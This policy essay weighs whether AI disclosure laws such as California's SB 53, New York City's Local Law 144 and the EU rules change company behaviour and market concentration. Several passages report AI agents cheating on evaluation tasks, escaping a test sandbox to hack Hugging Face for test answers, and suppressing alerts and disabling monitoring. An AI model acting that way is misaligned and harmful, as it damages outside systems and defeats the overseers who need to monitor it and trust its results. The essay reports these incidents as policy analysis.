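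Fines also don't apply to claims that are true but poorly supported. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. A prosecutor couldn't call the survey a lie, but readers who know the claim rests on it can give the claim less weight.

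### What outside evaluators saw in 2025 and 2026

Most outside evaluators get no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few groups have had much more. Four developers shared their most capable internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August Wijk and colleagues published their investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

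| Subject | What outsiders saw | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | The model before its release | Two evaluators each had less than a week |
| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | The models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI | Companies could remove private information or silently drop out |
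| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI's staff | Six days on site; OpenAI could remove private information |

The time allowed for Sonnet 4.5 was well short of the 20 business days that the EU code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues note. An evaluation tied to a release can also come too late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's study of the four developers improved on this because it did not depend on a release date. METR lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October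 2026.

METR had good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still could not produce a reliable number. It tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A company could truthfully report either figure in a system card, so an auditor has to check the scoring rules as well as the result.

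METR is unusually frank about its own independence. It takes no payment for this work, but it needs the companies' cooperation. In the four-company study, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It says OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

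### Regulators' technical staff

A regulator can demand access that METR has to negotiate, but it needs experts who can use it. Auditing eight developers every year, with a team of six spending three months on each, would occupy only 12 people full-time. But those 12 would have to cover biology, computer security and the inner workings of models, and Brundage and colleagues say most governments struggle to recruit and keep such experts. A new team would also need tools, which the auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues often had to build from scratch.

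Governments already use outside evaluators' expertise. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK AI Security Institute. This helps a small office, but it also means a regulator may rely on evaluators who need the goodwill of the companies it regulates. The regulator could reduce that dependence by using its legal powers to order companies to grant access, but it would still need enough technical staff to tell a good report from a bad one.

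## Do disclosure rules change what companies do and what the public knows?

A disclosure law deserves credit only for information that companies would not have published anyway. The best record of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. They score each developer out of 100, with one point for each indicator. About a third of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third cover the model and its tests, and the rest cover how people use the model and the effects of that use. For example, a company earns one of the points by naming its five largest sources of licensed data.

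The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. According to Wan, Klyman and colleagues, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the first edition used only information that was already public. For the second, the researchers asked companies for reports and published them, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A ranking with no legal force therefore led companies to disclose more, at least for a year. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

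The fall in 2025 looks worse than it was, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that scored low. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

Some companies did become less transparent, though. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost two to six. Stricter marking can't explain all of these declines. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, and that Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

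IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, took the next two places. A corporate buyer can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the documents, which may be why these companies disclose more than the makers of popular chatbots. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to make companies more open about subjects such as training data.

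This third edition came out in December 2025, weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the law but can't show what the law has changed.

### New York City's hiring-software law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, has a longer record than the frontier safety laws. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35/50 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the law lets an employer keep using the tool whatever the ratio.

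Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). A team of 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from 18 of them, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules conclusions that people reached on other grounds. Each employer decides for itself whether its software fits that definition, and doesn't have to disclose its decision. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may use software it considers exempt, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the study could not calculate a compliance rate.

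Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a ratio of 0.60 would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. The maximum fine for not publishing is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an employer that did not publish for a month could owe about $44,000, but only if the city found out.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforces its law on hiring software. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the right department. Better call handling would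 help, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't call.

### California's first year under SB 53

Developers had already started publishing safety plans when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Twenty companies had promised such plans at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul. CSIS similarly finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The additional plans published in 2026, such as the separate one Anthropic wrote for SB 53, are therefore weak evidence that the law changed much. Its more important additions, both soon tested, were to make companies' promises enforceable and to require incident reports.

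In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category, but the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have added the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had clarified in the model's safety report that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the requirement.

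A serious weakness of the law is that it punishes companies for breaking promises they write themselves. If the wording is unclear, a company can publish a convenient interpretation along with the model. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures. California does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

A breach in July tested the incident-reporting rule. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, after inferring that it might hold the answers to their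 test. Hugging Face stopped the attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI didn't have to report the hack under SB 53, even in confidence, because the law's narrow definition of an incident leaves out a hack like this one, which injured nobody. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said it fell below the reporting threshold. European law did cover the hack, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the law may not cover future incidents. Californians learned about the hack because the victim noticed it and OpenAI chose to explain.

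In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no other major developer had yet asked for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted a narrow amendment covering conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. The amendment would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not a model that escaped its test environment without entering anyone else's system.

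The public can't yet know how many incidents developers did report in 2026, because the state's first summary isn't due until 2027.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI on legal grounds much older than SB 53. His office subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and he filed the suit on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he also says the company withheld details of dozens of incidents.

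Disclosure still contributed to the case. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's public safety promises deceptive, a claim that depends on the company having made them. He also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has this problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

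The lawsuit may make other developers more careful but also less candid, since California is using a voluntary admission against the company that made it. A stricter reporting duty would reduce that risk, because other companies would have admissions on file too.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), warning that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A Future of Life Institute review cited by KQED found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development in dangerous circumstances. Making frameworks enforceable gives companies a reason to weaken or drop commitments, but so does competition, and nobody has separated the two effects.

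### The facial-analysis audit that led to repairs

The clearest success came from outsiders who ran their own test. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three did well on light-skinned men and badly on dark-skinned women, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results.

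Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for dark-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
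| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and each made far fewer mistakes. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had error rates close to those of the named companies a year earlier. Since there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, the comparison can't prove that publicity caused the improvement, but the size and timing of the changes make that likely. Companies could also have tuned their programs to the kind of photographs in the test, in which case the gains on other photographs might be smaller.

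No law required any of this, and the researchers needed only black-box access. They had a single number for each company. Engineers could fix the fault by collecting better data and retraining, but making the program more accurate didn't settle whether the police should use it.

### Whether people read and understand disclosures

Publicity worked in that case even though hardly any of the people in the photographs would have read the study. Many disclosure laws, however, depend on ordinary people reading the disclosures. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that such laws usually fail. They say most people don't want to study a complicated subject before every decision, and often couldn't understand the documents if they tried. A long document overloads the reader, and even short ones become unmanageable when every bank, hospital and website supplies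 its own.

System cards are long, and new ones come out often. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, lists the GPT-6 Astra system card at 28,000 words, which takes almost two hours to read at 240 words a minute. The site lists nine OpenAI cards from April 2025 to September 2026, so a customer who read them all would have had a new one about every two months. Short summaries like the site's are a sensible response, although someone has to decide what to leave out.

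Making a system easier to understand doesn't reliably help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but no better at deciding when to follow it. People who saw the model's formula were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

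Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found similar results in a wider review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant benefit from adding explanations. Most of these experiments measured how well people did a task, so the results are more relevant to a caseworker using AI than to an applicant deciding whether to appeal. But they cast doubt on the hope that an explanation will lead a human overseer to catch the system's errors.

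People can also believe a disclosure and still be swayed by the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Nearly all of those participants believed it, but the arguments persuaded them just as much as they persuaded the others.

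Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is much weaker when the reader is an expert or when companies respond before anyone reads the disclosure. Several American food makers removed trans fats, which contribute to heart disease, before a 2006 rule required them to list the amount on labels. Even if only a few shoppers read the labels, those shoppers, along with journalists and rival brands, could hurt sales.

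### When disclosure has worked

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and described a cycle that a policy must complete to work. People get the information when they are making a decision and choose differently because of it, and then the company notices their choices and improves its product.

A well-known example of a disclosure rule is restaurant hygiene grading. From 1998, Los Angeles County required restaurants to display a letter grade near the entrance so diners could compare restaurants. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues challenged the finding on hospital admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A large salmonella outbreak had struck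 Southern California before the grades began, and nearby counties that didn't change their grading showed the same fall in admissions. The grades may have changed what restaurants did without making diners measurably healthier.

The cycle can be written as a rough calculation. Suppose a company must publish a fault that would cost C to repair. It has a financial reason to make the repair if

p × q × L > C

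where p is the chance that someone able to act sees and understands the disclosure, q is the chance that this person then acts, and L is what the company would lose. Suppose the repair costs $2 million and the company could lose $20 million in sales. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the expected loss is $4 million and the company should repair the fault. If it buries the fault in a 28,000-word document and p falls to 0.05, the expected loss is only $400,000. Even if everyone reads the disclosure, q will be close to zero when customers have no better product to switch to and no regulator can intervene.

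A company will also disclose a fault only if it expects to be worse off hiding it. The cases differ most on this point.

| Case | Could a company stay silent? | Could readers compare companies? | Who could act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | No, outsiders ran the test | Yes, by error rate | Customers, journalists | Large repairs at the three named companies |
| Los Angeles restaurants | No, inspectors gave the grade | Yes, by letter | Diners | Better hygiene scores, disputed effect on illness |
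| Local Law 144 | Yes, by deciding the software was exempt | Only among the few that published | Applicants with little choice, a city department that rarely checked | 18 of 391 employers posted audits |
| SB 53 and the Hugging Face hack | Yes, the law required no report | No | The attorney general, legislators | A lawsuit under older laws, a proposed amendment |

In the two more successful cases, someone other than the company produced the number. That suggests legislators should focus less on adding subjects that a system card must cover and more on requiring a few standard tests that outsiders run on every model. Such tests wouldn't suit every subject. No letter grade could sum up how a company guards against a biological attack. That takes a long report, which is most useful to a regulator with the staff to study it and the power to order changes.

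New York could fix its hiring law more simply by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses hiring software and why it considers any of it exempt. An employer that said nothing would then be visibly breaking the law, and a false declaration would give investigators a specific claim to check.

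## Do disclosure rules loosen or tighten the hold of the largest firms?

Standard tests that outsiders run on every model could help little-known developers most. For example, a hospital that can't tell whether a famous company's chatbot or a newcomer's gives safer advice will probably buy the famous one. But if a trusted test shows that 4% of the famous chatbot's answers contain dangerous advice, compared with 2% of the newcomer's, the newcomer can compete on safety as well as price.

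Disclosure can also expose deals that shut rivals out. A competition authority can't challenge an exclusive contract, or a cloud company's practice of reserving its newest chips for its own products, until it learns about it. The OECD recommends more market transparency for roughly this reason, and it also recommends interoperability and closer scrutiny of partnerships.

But buyers can already compare models on price and ability. The OECD's comparisons rely on data from Artificial Analysis, a private company that tests models without being legally required to. New disclosure rules would add the most information on subjects that private testers can't reach, such as unpublished safety results and the contracts between developers and cloud companies. The state safety laws cover some of those safety results but almost none of the contracts.

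### Fixed costs and size thresholds

However, complying with a disclosure rule costs money, and much of the cost is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with the company. A lawyer needs about as long to read a statute for a firm of 50 people as for one of 50,000. If compliance costs F a year and the company's annual revenue is R, the burden as a share of revenue is F/R. The table uses an assumed cost of $2 million a year.

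| Yearly revenue | Burden if everyone must comply | Burden if only firms above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | None |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* uses a very similar example to argue that uniform rules favour incumbents. It also cites the fall in the number of American community banks from 6,802 to 4,750 between 2012 and 2019, after Congress tightened financial regulation. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the new rules can explain only part of the decline.

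R Street's arithmetic is right for a rule that covers every firm, but a revenue threshold removes the burden from the $10 million firm. SB 53 nearly does this because most of its duties apply only to large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out.

Few small firms train models large enough to be covered. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to an earlier draft of the bill, cites an estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. That draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and even at that level only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, more small firms will cross the computing threshold and depend on the revenue threshold to stay exempt.

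Thresholds also have drawbacks. They can discourage a company from growing past the line, though a cost of 0.4% of revenue seems too small to do that. A developer that has just crossed the threshold also pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the $20 billion company does. Customers may undo the exemption too, because a bank that gets a full system card from OpenAI may ask a start-up for one even if the law doesn't require it.

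AB 2013 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold, so the fixed-cost objection applies more strongly to them. The objection is weaker against AB 2013 than it seems, because the largest developers have published disclosures of a page or two, which is apparently enough to comply.

SB 53 also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, according to the California Legislature. If the state builds CalCompute and lets small developers use it, they could save far more on computing than they would spend on compliance.

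### Estimates of what compliance costs

There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The nearest substitute is an estimate for a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, starts from the department's total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers in a separate estimate, each company would spend about $33,500 a year.

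Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low, but their members would have had to do the reporting. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and got first-year estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours. He calls all these numbers "heroic".

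Even the highest of them, $815,500, is 0.16% of $500 million. Adding a basic outside audit, which Brundage and colleagues priced at up to $600,000, brings the total to just under 0.3%. These costs alone are unlikely to drive out any company that has to follow SB 53's main rules.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the foundation model duties in an early draft of the AI Act. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to find the costs small. But it used the most demanding draft available and assumed San Francisco salaries, both of which raise the estimate.

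| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Critics of regulation could also cite this table. Investment grows 33-fold from top to bottom while the compliance cost less than doubles, so compliance takes up a share of the smallest developer's investment 19 times as large as the largest developer's. The shares are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of buying chips and a year of salaries as investment. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing bill for training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. A compliance cost of €0.8 million would be roughly a sixth of that bill, though the bill leaves out staff, research and failed experiments. The final Act spares developers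 like DeepSeek most of this expense, because its safety-testing duties normally begin at 10²⁵ operations and V3 used fewer.

Some estimates are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites Laurer and colleagues (2021), who estimated that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and Koh and colleagues (2024), who estimated that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Laurer and colleagues, who had worked on the European Commission's cost study, meant 17% as an upper limit for high-risk systems whose makers had previously done none of the required work. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office of about $600,000 to get one high-risk system ready and another $100,000 a year.

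These sums cover testing and quality control as well as documents, so they overstate the cost of disclosure. But a start-up that sells hiring software may have only a few million dollars in revenue, and a cost of $600,000 could keep it out of the market.

Software may reduce the cost of compliance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. A small firm could then subscribe to compliance software instead of hiring a compliance department, although it might have to buy the software from one of its largest competitors.

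### What happened after the GDPR

The fullest evidence on how rules about information affect market structure comes from the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

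A week after the regulation took effect in May, the sites' use of outside suppliers had fallen by 15%, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%. The sites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook than to keep smaller companies. R Street Institute cites the 17% as proof that regulation consolidates markets, but omits that both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall by the end of the year. A difference remained only in advertising, where use of suppliers was 6% lower and concentration was 6.3% higher.

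The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years, and the GDPR applied so widely that Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Small suppliers may have regained their customers because the market adjusted, or because websites stopped worrying about the law. In the second case, stricter enforcement could have made the concentration last.

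The websites apparently kept the large suppliers because those suppliers seemed better or legally safer. An AI law could have the same effect if it makes customers responsible for what a supplier discloses. A European bank that owes applicants an explanation may prefer a developer whose large legal department can help write it. SB 53 gives customers no such reason to choose a large developer, because only the developer has to comply. On this evidence, explanation duties are more likely than publication duties to push customers towards large suppliers.

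The second GDPR study found much larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the regulation took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would, in the long run, lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

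Janßen and colleagues assume that a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, r, is greater than its development cost, C. The GDPR changed both sides of that comparison. In simplified form, the condition became

r − Δ > C + K

where K is the cost of complying and Δ is the revenue lost through limits on using personal data. In a survey of 650 German developers, 38% of those who earned money from advertising reported lower revenue. A duty to publish test results adds to K but leaves Δ near zero, unless the company has to reveal a valuable secret. The GDPR also applied to hobbyists with one app, while SB 53 mostly applies to companies worth billions. Both differences suggest that the app study greatly overstates what a frontier disclosure law would do.

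It is also a before-and-after comparison, because the GDPR affected apps all over the world and left few others to compare them with. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, so the GDPR didn't only prevent failures. That should worry anyone writing a rule without a threshold. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which start-up will become a serious rival, so a rule that deters many start-ups will probably deter some future rivals too.

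### When published prices helped the sellers

A Danish disclosure policy meant to increase competition seems to have reduced it. A few companies sold most of the country's ready-mixed concrete. They posted high list prices but gave customers large secret discounts. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to publish what each seller actually charged, so that builders could shop around.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, followed the prices of two grades of concrete from 18 production sites. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. In the Aarhus area, prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but within two years this variation fell to 2–4%. The largest discounts disappeared.

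A made-up example shows why publication could do this. Two plants split 100 loads a month evenly, and each earns €20 profit a load, or €1,000 a month. If one secretly cuts its price by €5, it wins 80 loads and makes 80 × €15 = €1,200. Once its rival notices and matches the cut, they split the loads evenly again and each makes €750.

| When the rival finds out | Gain before | Loss after | Result over a year |
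|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 12 × €200 = €2,400 | None yet | €2,400 better off |
| After 3 months | 3 × €200 = €600 | 9 × €250 = €2,250 | €1,650 worse off |

The Danish authority published its figures about three months late, which was soon enough to make a secret discount a bad bet.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. They admit that they had no prices from before publication began or from regions where the authority published nothing, so the case is strong but not conclusive. They also cite studies finding that American railway freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of their contracts. The Danish authority stopped publishing concrete prices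 in 1996.

This sort of coordination is harder with AI models than with concrete, because models differ in quality and new ones come out every month, while concrete of a given grade is the same everywhere and new sellers rarely appear. Developers already post their standard prices online, and none of the disclosure laws requires them to publish individual discounts.

The danger is greater in cloud computing, where three companies hold most of the market and negotiate privately with large customers. If a law made them publish the price each AI developer pays for chips, each could see when another had undercut it. Legislators could avoid this by requiring cloud companies to publish which contracts are exclusive and to send the prices only to a competition authority.

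Companies might also coordinate on safety. Public frameworks let each developer see what the others have promised, which could encourage them to match the strictest promise or the weakest. OpenAI's published framework allows it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protections.

### What competition authorities learned about AI deals

Competition authorities can demand information that companies haven't published. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

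The staff found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to be consulted or exercise control. The developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Some terms gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The staff warned that such deals, whose terms would not appear in a system card, could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other start-ups to get computing power.

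The staff report proposed no remedy, and it came out three days before a new president took office. The inquiry may still have affected the companies' conduct. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while authorities in several countries were examining the two companies' relationship. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat, and nobody outside the company can show that the inquiries caused the decision.

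Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further but achieved little more. In April 2024 it reported finding a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It then examined five deals between large technology companies and AI developers under its merger powers, and by March 2025 it had let all of them stand. The authority had learned a great deal about the deals, but it decided that four of them, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, didn't meet the legal test for a merger review, so it had no power under merger law to change them.

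### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act combines disclosure requirements with power to change how companies behave. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services many businesses need to reach customers, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A company normally qualifies only if it has either €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so start-ups don't pay for compliance.

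Several of the Act's duties concern information. A gatekeeper must:

- tell advertisers and publishers each day, on request and free of charge, what they paid or earned for each advertisement
- tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of other digital companies, even those too small for an ordinary merger review
- give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers, and publish an overview
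- report on how it complies with the Act, and publish a summary

The first duty gives customers the information they need to compare services. The second lets officials see when a large company is buying up young rivals. The Act also forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above competitors' in search results, so evidence of favouritism can lead directly to an order or a fine.

The Act's reach into AI is limited because its list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but doesn't mention foundation models. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to treat Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as gatekeepers. If it does, it could stop them from using their business customers' private data to compete with those customers, which could matter more for AI start-ups than any rule about system cards. Marciniak notes that the Commission's 2024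 analysis of generative AI had already identified cloud services, partnerships and distribution as possible sources of market power.

### Open-source exemptions

An exemption for open-source models could help small firms by saving paperwork for developers who release such models and by keeping free models available to start-ups that can't afford to train their own. The OECD credits open-source development with lowering entry costs, pushing down incumbents' prices and making customers less dependent on a few suppliers. But it warns that a company can use a free model to draw developers into its ecosystem and bundle other products with it.

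Large companies such as Meta and Alibaba also release free models, and they can afford to comply with disclosure rules without an exemption. The EU withholds its exemption for free models from those with systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, it also excludes models whose licences restrict companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's did.

*SB 53 FAQs* describes a California bill that took a different approach. It gave open-source developers no general exemption, but relied on size thresholds to protect the small ones and didn't punish developers for failing to report incidents they couldn't have known about. This suits the problem better, because how easily a company can bear the cost of compliance depends on its size rather than on how it licenses its models.

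### Whether the remedy has a problem to solve

All of this assumes that a few firms have a hold on AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, deny it for general-purpose models. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a quantity Q. AI seems to fit. If training a leading model costs $1 billion and answering a question costs almost nothing, two companies spend nearly twice as much as one to serve the same customers.

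Goldstein and Salib reply that the second company doesn't have to spend $1 billion, because ability grows much more slowly than training costs. If ten times as much computing removed only a fifth of a model's errors, a rival that spent $100 million would be close behind, and better methods would soon let it catch up. They put the usual delay at about six months. They also argue that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so data from millions of users gives a company less of an advantage. They think a little market power may even be useful, because the hope of temporary high profits leads companies to fund research. They suggest doing "nothing, at least for now" about any market power that does exist.

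The argument fits the rapid turnover among leading models, but Goldstein and Salib deliberately set aside chips, cloud computing and companies that work in several layers of the industry. A rival can catch up cheaply only if it can rent computers and learn from what the leaders have done. If the leaders keep their best models for internal use or for chosen customers, rivals could take longer to catch up.

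If Goldstein and Salib are right about the market for models, disclosure is not needed to break a monopoly in it, and supporters have to justify disclosure on grounds of safety, fairness and the rights of the people affected. Thresholds then matter more, because a rule that keeps small challengers out does more harm in a market that has many of them. Disclosure would be more useful against market power in chips and cloud computing, which most of the new laws barely cover.
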